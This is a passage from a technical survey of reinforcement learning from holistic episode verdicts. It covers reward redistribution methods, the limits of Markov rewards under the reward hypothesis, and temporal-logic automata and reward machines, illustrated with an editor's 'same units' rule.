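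In *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, Xiao and Yu (AAAI 2026) criticize earlier methods for treating each step's reward as independent of the others. They model the reward function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs usually have similar outputs. Each step's target is the episode's score minus the predicted rewards of all the other steps, and the method adjusts the reward function to make these targets as likely as possible. Ordinary squared-error regression is the special case with no correlation between steps and no noise.

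This may help when data are scarce, but it doesn't make the verdict easier to represent. For every step, the target minus the prediction equals the error in the predicted total. The Gaussian process changes how training shares that error among the steps. The agent still receives an average reward that depends only on the current state and action, so a metric second part gets the same reward after a metric first part as after an imperial one. Xiao and Yu model dependence between the rewards of similar steps, whereas the editor's rule makes a step's reward depend on earlier steps. Their method beat IRCR and RRD on four simulated robots, with five runs each, but all the scores were true sums of step rewards.

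*Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a less restrictive model, the reward bag transformer. It learns from a score for each "bag", a stretch of consecutive steps that may be as long as the whole episode. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, first processes the steps in order. A further layer then makes each step's reward depend on both earlier and later steps in the bag, so the rewards are not Markov. The model is trained to make the rewards in each bag add up to its score and to predict the next state. It could represent the editor's rule exactly by giving ½ to each part of a consistent report and 0 to each part of a mixed one.

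### RUDDER's way of keeping the total

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) had already offered a reply to the objection that step rewards distort a verdict. It trains a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to predict the final score from the episode so far. Each step's reward is the change in this prediction. These rewards are the telescoping increments from the first section, with the predicted verdict as the value of each partial episode.

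Suppose the predictor is accurate for a policy that writes each part in metric 80% of the time. It predicts a pass with probability 0.8 after a metric first part and 0.2 after an imperial one. The second part then determines the verdict.

| Report | Reward for first part | Reward for second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric, metric | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Metric, imperial | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Imperial, metric | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
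| Imperial, imperial | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

The totals equal the verdicts, including the verdict on the all-imperial report. The 80% still affects how the credit is split between the parts, but not the total. According to this reply, the harm comes from forcing each step's reward to depend only on the current state and action, not from spreading the verdict over the steps.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that two decision processes have the same optimal policies if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that observe only part of the state, provided that each trajectory keeps its total. The ideal redistribution in *RUDDER* also makes the expected sum of all later rewards zero after every step. An action's immediate reward then contains all the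 information about its effect, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the end of the episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prove that rewards with this property are in general not Markov.

Work on language models has adopted the condition on totals. *RREDCoT* (2026) divides one score among the segments of a model's written reasoning using weights that add up to 1. It warns that several popular methods use weights that don't, which changes the optimal policy. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) rewards intermediate turns of a conversation and gives the last turn the final score minus the credit already assigned. With this kind of correction, a poor predictor misplaces credit but does not change the total.

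### Does keeping the total solve the problem?

An agent that remembers the first part of the report learns to match its units. If the first part uses imperial units, a second part in imperial earns 0.8 and one in metric earns −0.2. Under the additive fit, the same agent learned to write the second part in metric and had its report rejected.

A learner without memory ends up with the same totals as the additive fit, because it averages the second part's reward over all the beginnings in the data. A metric second part earns 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.12 on average, and an imperial one earns 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.48. Adding the rewards for the first part gives totals of 0.92, 0.32, 0.32 and −0.28. The same thing happens whenever steps in the data are independent, because averaging the increments over the past leaves only each step's separate effect on the average verdict.

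Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) do this averaging on purpose in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*. They train a recurrent network to value partial episodes and take the differences between successive values. They then train a second network to predict each difference from the current state and action alone, since standard algorithms expect a reward of that form. They prove that the resulting rewards have the right expected total under the policy that produced the data. In the units example, the verdicts and fitted totals both average 0.68 over the data, but the all-imperial report has a verdict of 1 and a fitted total of −0.28. Lin and colleagues assume that the episode's score is a true sum, and a holistic verdict violates this assumption.

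The agent's value function can also do the averaging, even if nobody redistributes the reward. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the score is a sum of step rewards but arrives late. Half of the episodes start in state A, where the agent chooses between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.01. The other half start in state B, where an unavoidable step has a reward of −1. The better action in A and the step in B both lead to state D, while the worse action leads to state C. The agent learns the total only after leaving C or D.

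If the agent always chooses the good action, D is followed by a score of 1 half the time and −1 the other half. A value function that uses only the current state gives D a value of 0 and C a value of 0.01, so the agent switches to the poor action. Regression solves this because any step rewards that fit the scores exactly add up to 1 on the good action's route from A. When the score is a true sum of step rewards, an additive fit can therefore remove an error that training on the raw score would cause.

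Han and colleagues instead train a value function that takes in all the steps since the last score. They also ask when a policy can do without this memory. One condition they consider is that any two continuations rank the same way by score after every past. This excludes reversals like the editor's, but Han and colleagues show that the best policy may still need the past. It need not depend on the past under a stronger condition, that the difference in score between two continuations is the same after every past. This condition is the interchange test with its terms rearranged.

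The practical version of the method splits the value into one term for the past and another for the current state and action. This reduces noise, but the choice of action then depends only on the second term, so the agent could not learn to write metric units after metric and imperial after imperial. The agent's choice of action therefore has to depend on memory of earlier steps, and giving memory only to the reward model or value function is not enough.

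### What experiments with other kinds of score show

The most direct experiments come from Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*. They took five simulated control tasks, hid the step rewards $r_t$, and gave the agent one score per segment. The segments were between 5 and 500 steps long. Besides the plain sum, they used three other scores for a segment of n steps:

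- The sum of squares, $\sum_t |r_t|\,r_t$, gives extra weight to large rewards.
- The square of the sum, $\left|\sum_t r_t\right|\sum_t r_t$, bends the total.
- The soft maximum is n times a weighted average of the step rewards, with weights proportional to $e^{3r_t}$, so the highest rewards count most.

Their own model, the composite delayed reward transformer (CoDeTr), predicts a score as $\sum_t w_t\hat r_t$. The reward $\hat r_t$ may depend on every step up to t, and the weight $w_t$ on the whole segment. When the true score was a plain sum, the learned weights stayed close to 1. With the soft maximum, they were largest at the steps with the highest rewards.

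CoDeTr did better than the other methods in most environments with the three altered scores, and about as well as the best of them on plain sums. On the altered scores, methods that assume a sum fell well behind. The results for a four-legged robot, averaged over three runs with different random seeds and segments of 25 to 200 steps, are typical:

| Score | Additive in the step rewards' own states and actions? | IRCR | RRD | Reward bag transformer | CoDeTr |
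|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | yes | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Sum of squares | yes | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Square of the sum | no | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Soft maximum | no | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The rows have different scales. An agent that steadily earned 57% of the maximum step reward would score 0.57 on the plain sum but 0.57² ≈ 0.32 on either of the squared scores. A fall from 0.57 to 0.28 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent walks much worse, and only scores in the same row can be safely compared.

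Tang and colleagues attribute the additive methods' poor results to their reliance on sums, but the results on the sum of squares do not support this. That score is a sum of step rewards, since $|r_t|\,r_t$ depends only on the current state and action. Yet RRD reached only 8% of CoDeTr's result on it, compared with 29% on the square of the sum and 41% on the soft maximum. A plausible reason is that squaring spreads the step rewards further apart, while RRD penalises variation within an episode. The reward bag transformer does not represent additive methods well, because its step rewards depend on the whole bag. On the soft maximum, the gap between the transformer and CoDeTr is smaller than the spread between runs.

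The 2025 paper on the reward bag transformer repeats the tests on the three altered scores with six runs each, and its model again beats IRCR and RRD. The paper also includes two tasks with a single yes-or-no result per episode. When a simulated arm had to reach a target, training directly on the yes-or-no results scored 532 on average, RRD 347, and the reward bag transformer 736. When the task was to catch a ball in a cup, direct training scored 647, RRD 666, and the reward bag transformer 972. Results varied a lot between runs, but RRD's additive fit gave little or no benefit over direct training in either task.

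These experiments test only mild departures from additivity. An agent that earned the highest possible reward at every step would also get the highest possible score under all three altered rules, so even a badly fitted sum can steer the agent towards good behaviour. The longest segments are half an episode, so the agent still gets two scores per episode rather than one. RUDDER's guarantee does not hold when CoDeTr trains the agent, because CoDeTr computes each reward from only the previous 100 steps, and these rewards need not add up to the score.

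A harder test would use a rule like the editor's, in which the better action depends on what came before, and episodes would begin randomly. Training agents with and without memory on each reward model would then separate errors in the fitted rewards from errors in the policy that learns from them.

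## Which goals can no reward on states and actions express?

Fitted rewards can fail because the data are narrow or the method is poor. A designer who writes the rewards by hand avoids both problems. These rewards don't have to reproduce every verdict, as long as an agent that maximises them behaves as the overseer wants. According to the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, such rewards always exist, because every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical reward. Researchers have since found goals for which the hypothesis fails, and have worked out which assumptions would make it true.

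### Three ways to describe a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent. The environment is finite and known, the discount factor is fixed, and policies are Markov and deterministic. They consider three ways to describe a task:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Rewards express the task if all acceptable policies share the highest expected return and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
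- **An ordering of policies.** The designer ranks some or all policies, with ties allowed, and expected returns must follow the ranking.
- **An ordering of trajectories.** The designer ranks trajectories of a given length, and their discounted sums of rewards must follow the ranking.

For each description, some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them. The example that Abel and colleagues use has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. The editor's "same units" rule is its mirror image. Let MI be the policy that writes the first part in metric and the second in imperial, and name the other three in the same way. The editor accepts MM and II. Whatever the rewards and the discount factor γ, the return of a policy XY is $r_1(X) + \gamma r_2(Y)$, so the interchange test gives

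$$V(MM) + V(II) = V(MI) + V(IM).$$

If MM and II both have the highest return, v, then the returns of MI and IM add up to 2v. Neither can exceed v, so both equal v. Any rewards that make both acceptable policies optimal therefore make the unacceptable ones optimal too. The looser version also fails, because MM and II cannot both beat MI and IM when the two pairs have the same total return.

The designer could reward metric units in both parts, which makes MM the only optimal policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a designer can make any deterministic Markov policy optimal by rewarding its actions with +1 and all others with −1. If a task is just one such policy, the reward hypothesis is true but not very useful, since the designer must already know the solution. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian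 Rewards* that making the right policy optimal is not enough, because training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments. The rewards also need to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

How much a designer asks for changes the answer even for very simple rules:

| Rule for two steps | Acceptable policies tied for best | Acceptable policies better than the rest | Acceptable policies tied, and the rest tied |
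|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps correct | yes | yes | no |
| At least one step correct | no | yes | no |
| Same units | no | no | no |

The last column is the ordering that a yes-or-no verdict gives. A reward of 1 per correct step ranks the fully correct policy first, but it also ranks one error above two, which the verdict does not do. Of the three rules, "same units" is the only one that fails in every column and the only one that no increasing function of a sum can reproduce.

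### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

Abel and colleagues show how to compute whether any reward on states and actions can express a given task in a given environment. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it is expected to visit each state and action, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and adding up the results gives the policy's expected return, so "policy g beats policy f by at least ε" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under such inequalities, finds the rewards with the largest ε. These rewards express the task if that ε is positive, and otherwise no suitable rewards exist.

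For a set of acceptable policies, the program checks only the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time without ever lowering its return. A path of such changes from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable optimum must pass through a fringe policy, so if every acceptable policy has a higher return than every fringe policy, it also has a higher return than all other unacceptable policies.

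In the editor's task, the fringe is MI and IM. The program requires MM and II to have equal returns and to exceed the returns of both MI and IM by ε. Because the returns of MM and II add up to the same total as those of MI and IM, ε cannot be positive, and the procedure reports that no reward exists.

The procedure runs in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description. The description can be very large, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The procedure also needs rewards that can take any numerical value. If rewards must come from a fixed, finite set, one version of the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The same approach can find a single reward for several environments, but such a reward may not exist even when the task is expressible in each environment separately.

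Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each setting, and in nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible. The expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A natural example of an inexpressible set comes from a grid task in which the agent may move in any of four directions but must always move in the same one. The state records only the agent's position, so no reward makes exactly these four policies the best.

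### What an additive reward assumes about preferences

Another approach starts from the overseer's preferences and asks which conditions guarantee a reward. It builds on the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, here applied to lotteries over episodes:

- **Completeness:** the overseer can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
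- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than a coin flip between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. An overseer who ranks policies by their average verdict satisfies all four axioms, whatever rule produces the verdict. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) notes that the axioms already provide a reward for each step, which is the telescoping increment from the first section and depends on the entire past.

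A Markov reward needs a further condition on what happens when a step t comes in front of two possible continuations, A and B. Bowling and colleagues call theirs temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it says that

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big],$$

where $t\cdot A$ means t followed by A, and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The extra step may shrink the difference between the continuations, but by a factor that depends only on the step. To derive the reward, let B be the empty history, with utility 0. The equation then becomes $u(t\cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)u(A)$, and u(t) is the reward for step t. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences come from a Markov reward with a discount factor of this kind if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

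Suppose two histories are equally likely and one of them will get an extra step at the start. If γ(t) is always 1, the condition requires that the overseer not care which one gets it.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh order similar conditions from weak to strong. The table compares the conditions for episodes in which the state records only which step comes next.

| Condition added to the four axioms | In words | Utility of t followed by h | "All steps correct" | "Same units" |
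|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any rule for scoring episodes | any function of the history | fits | fits |
| Temporal γ-indifference | A step shrinks later differences by its own factor, possibly to zero | $r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$, with 0 ≤ γ ≤ 1 | fits | fails |
| Memorylessness | Continuations rank the same way after every past | $r(t) + m(t)u(h)$, with m > 0 | fails | fails |
| Additivity | Differences between continuations are the same after every past | $r(t) + u(h)$ | fails | fails |
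| Path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states matter | $\phi(\text{end}) - \phi(\text{start})$ | fails | fails |

The editor's rule breaks the fifth axiom because the difference between the same two continuations is +1 after a metric first part and −1 after an imperial one, and multiplying a fixed difference by non-negative factors cannot produce both values.

Rewards on states and actions can express "all steps correct" if the discount factor can change between steps. The designer can give a reward of 1 for a correct final step and 0 for every other step, and set the discount factor to 0 after a wrong step and 1 after a correct one. In effect, this ends the episode at the first error, after which no later step can change the verdict. The verdict is still not a sum of step rewards, but the Bellman equation works with this changing discount factor, and a Markov policy is optimal. The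 designer must be able to recognise an error from the current state and action. This result doesn't contradict Abel and colleagues, who assume a constant discount factor.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a discount factor that depends on the state and action and can exceed 1 for some steps. The derivation uses seven axioms, including dynamic consistency, which requires an agent's preferences today about tomorrow's plans to match the preferences it will have tomorrow. Pitis also proves that, for preferences that satisfy the axioms and have an optimal policy, some reward with a fixed discount factor gives the right value to optimal behaviour. But that reward can rank suboptimal plans in the wrong order. In an example about paths along a cliff, rewards that fit five of the seven plans with a discount factor of 0.9 reverse the order of the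 other two.

Pitis objects to treating finished trajectories as the basic objects of preference, and instead compares pairs of a starting state and a policy. If an agent took a serious risk and no harm resulted, an overseer who judges decisions rather than outcomes needs to know what the agent would have done if things had gone wrong. Completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared, is also open to doubt. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that some values, such as justice and mercy, may not be comparable.

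### Several objectives, risk and missed possibilities

Skalse and Abate ask when a single Markov reward can replace several. They prove that it can reproduce an ordering of policies based on several expected returns only if the ordering comes from a weighted sum of those returns. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out four common rules:

- maximise the most important objective and use the others only to break ties;
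- maximise whichever objective has the lowest expected return;
- reach as many thresholds as possible;
- maximise one objective once another has reached a threshold.

Some of these rules violate the original four axioms. Suppose one policy always scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, and another scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety. If a policy's value is the lower of its two expected returns, each is worth 0. An agent that flips a coin at the start to choose between them averages ½ on both objectives, so its value is ½. This violates independence, which implies that a coin flip between two equally good options is no better than either. An overseer who instead gave each episode the lower of its two scores would give every episode 0, with or without the coin flip. This rule satisfies the four axioms because it applies to individual episodes. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one average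 subject to a limit on another can also violate independence, which matters for chance constraints.

Risk-sensitive goals can satisfy the four axioms and still have no Markov reward. Skalse and Abate describe someone who prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model such caution by applying a concave function to the return, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ordering of policies unless the function is a straight line. The obstacle, as in the logistic example in the first section, is that the value of the next gamble depends on the running total.

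They also introduce "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done. One example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. If the agent never tries to return, its trajectory doesn't show whether it could have. In a single known environment, the designer could work out which states have no way back and penalise them. A reward written before the environment is known cannot do this, because the same state may have a way back in one environment but not in another.

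Different attitudes to time cause a further problem. In Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, an agent chooses at each step between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
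| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. If it makes the same calculation tomorrow, it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that if the objectives may have any discount factors, no combined preference can satisfy the four axioms, be dynamically consistent, and be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. The combined value would have to be a weighted sum of the separate values, and its discount factor would have to equal each of theirs, which is impossible when theirs differ.

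Enlarging the state with one extra parameter per objective solves the problem, and in this example the step number is enough. Valued from the start, play at the second step is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent should work. The total is an additive verdict under the definition in the first section, which allows rewards to depend on the step number. Pitis's theorem applies to rewards that depend only on the original state and action.

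### Does a richer state rescue the reward hypothesis?

The strongest objection to these results is that they keep the state fixed. Abel and colleagues describe this as a deliberate choice, and Bowling and colleagues report that a simple addition to the state resolves the two-action example. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that reward machines can express an ordering of this type that Markov rewards cannot. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that a reward machine holds enough memory to make the reward Markov again.

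In principle, a verdict on a finished episode can be written as a Markov reward at the last step if the state contains the whole history. But even then, no reward can express a goal that violates the independence or continuity axiom, such as maximising the lowest expected return. Any reward on complete histories still ranks policies by expected value, and such rankings always satisfy both axioms.

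The main reply is that the richer state may be too large to use. Pitis (2019) groups two histories together if they end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of future plans. The editor's rule needs only two such groups for the second part, but Pitis notes that there can be infinitely many groups even when the number of original states is finite. Bowling and colleagues add that the agent and the overseer may both lack the memory to compute a reward that depends on the whole history. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because there are so many possible histories.

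The agent may also be unable to observe the information. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where the designer observes more than the agent does. The reward can then be Markov in the designer's observations even though the agent cannot tell which situation it is in. For example, if only the editor knows which units the first part used, the editor can easily reward the agent for matching them, but the agent cannot match them reliably.

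Recent work has moved from whether a reward can express a goal to which way of writing the goal is most useful. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the form of a sentence and preferences to its meaning. Different rewards can express the same preference, but some are easier to learn from. They list several alternatives that can express more than a Markov reward, including constrained, risk-sensitive and lexicographic objectives, and mark most of them as compatible with dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation behind the Bellman equation. They also cite Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), who add a running total to the state so that an agent can aim to keep its return within a range. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a general theory of goals should adopt.

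*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes eliminating the reward function. It argues that maximising reward makes plans hard to interpret and narrows the range of solutions, and that planners should work directly with goals, constraints and a model of the world. This argument doesn't depend on any goal being inexpressible. Even when a suitable reward exists, a single number may not show which requirement the agent failed, and an overseer checking a rejected report would want to know that.

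## Can a larger state turn the verdict back into step rewards?

Storing the whole history in the state is rarely practical, since a report with 20 parts, each in metric or imperial units, has over a million possible histories. But the editor only needs to know whether the parts so far are all metric, all imperial or mixed. If the overseer can write the rule down, an algorithm can often find a small summary like this one, and adding it to the state turns the verdict into an ordinary reward. This works well when the summary is small and the agent can recognise the events in the rule.

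### Rewards that depend on the past

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) builds on the non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP), which Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove defined in 1996. An NMRDP has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, but its reward depends on the whole sequence of states so far. In the simplest example, a process moves between two states and the agent earns a reward only the first time the process reaches the second state.

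An ordinary MDP is equivalent to an NMRDP if it meets four conditions. Its states must be the original states with extra information attached, its actions must have the same effects, each original history must match exactly one history of the expanded process, and matching histories must earn the same reward at every step. The example needs four expanded states because they must distinguish the time up to the first visit from the time after it. An optimal policy for the expanded process is also an optimal history-dependent policy for the original one.

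Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove stated rewards in a temporal logic of the past. It adds two operators to "and", "or" and "not". "Previously f" holds if f held one step ago, and "f since g" holds if g held at some point and f has held at every later step. A designer lists formulas with a number beside each, and at every step the agent earns the numbers whose formulas hold. For the two-part report, it is enough to attach a reward of 1 to

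$$(\text{metric} \wedge \text{previously metric}) \vee (\text{imperial} \wedge \text{previously imperial}),$$

where "metric" means that the latest part uses metric units. The formula can't hold after the first part, which has no previous step.

To find out what the state must record, the conversion works backwards through the formula. If the second part is in metric, the formula holds exactly when "metric" held one step earlier, so the state must contain that fact. Long pasts need no more room than short ones, because

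$$f \text{ since } g \;=\; g \vee \big(f \wedge \text{previously}(f \text{ since } g)\big).$$

One stored truth value, updated at every step, therefore replaces the whole history of f and g. The simplest conversion stores the truth value of every part of the formula. A more careful one first works out which parts can still affect a reward. In an example with four original states, the simple conversion produces eight expanded states and the careful one produces six. The careful one needs fewer because the agent can enter a state from which it can never earn the reward, and what happened before then no longer matters.

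### From a formula to an automaton

Later researchers mostly use a logic that looks forward. Linear temporal logic on finite traces judges a complete episode with operators such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F). One example from Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, is the rule that a robot must eventually serve every coffee request. The editor's rule, for a report with any number of parts, is just as short:

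$$G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{coffee}) \qquad\qquad G\,\text{metric} \vee G\,\text{imperial}$$

An algorithm can translate each formula into a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and changes state as it reads events. We can build one by working out, after each event, what the rest of the episode must satisfy. After a metric part, "always imperial" has failed, so "always metric" remains. Another metric part leaves that requirement in place, while an imperial part makes the formula impossible to satisfy. The automaton therefore has four states: nothing written, all metric, all imperial and mixed. The coffee rule needs only two states, one for an outstanding request and one for none, and the episode passes if it ends with none outstanding.

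The last step is to take the product of the automaton and the environment. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's. The agent's action changes s with the usual probabilities, and the events of that step determine the new q. A reward for finishing in an accepting state depends only on the current pair, so standard algorithms apply. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, point out that the agent can keep track of q itself because past events determine it. Without this memory, an agent rewarded for making requested coffee may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making it.

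### How large the automaton can get

The worst-case number of automaton states depends on how the designer writes the rule. An automaton for a formula about the past can store which subformulas currently hold, so n subformulas require at most $2^n$ states. For a forward-looking formula, the usual translation first builds an automaton that may have several possible next states, where each state is a set of subformulas. Making it deterministic can require a state for every set of those sets, or about $2^{2^n}$. For five subformulas, the two counts are 32 and over four billion. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) gives these single- and double-exponential bounds, and *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) repeats them for planning. The two logics can express the same rules, but translating from one to the other can itself cause exponential growth.

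Brafman and colleagues report that the automata are manageable in most cases. Once a deterministic automaton exists, an algorithm can also shrink it to the smallest equivalent one in polynomial time. Two histories share a state in the smallest automaton if every possible continuation would lead to the same verdict for both. This explains why rules of similar length can have very different costs:

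| Rule | Automaton states |
|---|---|
| Never do any of ten forbidden things | 2 |
| Visit ten places in a fixed order | 11 |
| Visit ten places in any order | 1,024 |
| The tenth part from the end must be a summary | 1,024 |

The ten prohibitions need only one flag, because after the first violation it doesn't matter which rule the agent broke. A task that requires visiting places in any order needs a separate flag for each place. For the last rule, the automaton must record which of the latest ten parts were summaries, because the report could end after any part. If every report has the same length and the state includes the step number, one flag is enough for this rule.

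Rules about content can require more memory. Checking that a report never contradicts itself on ten yes-or-no claims requires recording whether the agent has asserted, denied or not yet mentioned each one, which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. This memory is finite but of little use to an algorithm that learns a separate value for each combination.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 to give a learning agent the same kind of memory. A designer can write one directly or generate it from a formula. In the later treatment by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, a simple reward machine has these parts:

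- a finite set U of machine states, with a starting state $u_0$, and a separate set F of terminal states;
- a transition function $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$, which gives the next machine state;
- a reward function $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$, which gives a number.

σ is the set of relevant events in the latest step. A labelling function, L(s, a, s′), detects these events from the environment's state before the action, the action and the state after it. In the general version, each machine state outputs a reward function on (s, a, s′), so the reward can also include penalties for things such as energy use. The 2018 version attached reward functions to the transitions instead.

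The machine for the two-part report has four states: start, M, I and end. An arrow leads from start to M for a metric first part, and another leads from start to I for an imperial one. M and I each have two arrows to the end, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | metric | M | 0 |
| Start | imperial | I | 0 |
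| M | metric | end | 1 |
| M | imperial | end | 0 |
| I | metric | end | 0 |
| I | imperial | end | 1 |

If the agent writes both parts in imperial, the machine goes from the start to I and then to the end, with rewards of 0 and 1, which add up to the editor's verdict of 1. If the agent writes the second part in metric instead, the machine passes through the same states but both rewards are 0, so the total is 0, which matches the editor's rejection. The verdict is now a sum of step rewards that depend only on the current environment state, machine state and action.

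For longer reports, the designer adds a "mixed" state and an event for submitting the report.

### Learning when the agent knows the machine

The simplest method is ordinary Q-learning on the product. The agent keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the discounted reward that follows from taking action a in environment state s and machine state u. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

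$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a').$$

The agent therefore has one estimate for a metric second part after M and another after I, so it can match the first part's units when a client's data determine them.

Toro Icarte and colleagues improve on this baseline with counterfactual experience. Because the agent has access to the machine, it can compute the reward the same step would have earned in every other machine state. Suppose the agent writes a metric second part after a metric first part. It learns from the real reward of 1 in state M and also from the reward of 0 it would have received in state I. After trying each unit once in the second part, it has evidence about all four combinations. This works because the machine doesn't affect how the environment responds. With tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for each combination, the method converges to an optimal policy if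 the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The method requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from steps the current policy would not have taken, so it doesn't apply directly to the policy gradient methods in the first section.

The machine can also supply shaping rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat it as a small decision process in which the agent can make any event happen, and compute the value of each machine state:

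$$v(u)=\max_\sigma\big[\delta_r(u,\sigma)+\gamma\, v(\delta_u(u,\sigma))\big].$$

They then use $\Phi = -v$ in the shaping formula from the first section. In one task, an agent gets a reward of 1 for taking coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. With γ = 0.9, $v$ is 0.9 before the agent has coffee and 1 afterwards. Shaping adds 0.09 for each step without coffee and 0.1 for each step carrying it, which gives the agent a reason to pick it up.

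Breaking a decoration ends the episode, and with shaping it earns the agent 0.9 or 1.0. That is exactly what the agent could earn by wandering around forever, since 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 and 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Delivering the coffee earns 2, so the best policy stays the same. For the two-part report, shaping provides no guidance on the first part, because M and I have the same value.

A hierarchical method trains a separate policy for each move between machine states, while a higher-level policy chooses among the moves. It tends to learn quickly but can settle on a poor solution, because each low-level policy completes its move as fast as possible. For example, it may fetch coffee from the nearest coffee machine even if another is on the way to the office. *T4NMTD* (Miao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also divides a task along the automaton's transitions and trains the sub-tasks in parallel, but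 adds a mechanism to reduce this short-sightedness.

### What the machine gains in practice

Toro Icarte and colleagues got their clearest results with a simulated robot that had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps, earning a reward of 1,000 for each lap. Averaged over 20 runs, the agent with counterfactual experience completed nine laps by the end of training and the hierarchical agent about six. The hierarchical agent ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, while the other agent learned to brake before turning. The same underlying algorithm without either method did no better than random behaviour, even after 30 million steps.

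In a second task, the robot earned a large reward only for reaching the last of five points in a line. The hierarchical agent did best, reaching it in under 90 steps. Counterfactual experience helped only a little, because imagining the robot in another machine state rarely led to a reward. Both methods need more computation per step than plain Q-learning. Shaping helped plain Q-learning and counterfactual experience in grid worlds but not in continuous environments.

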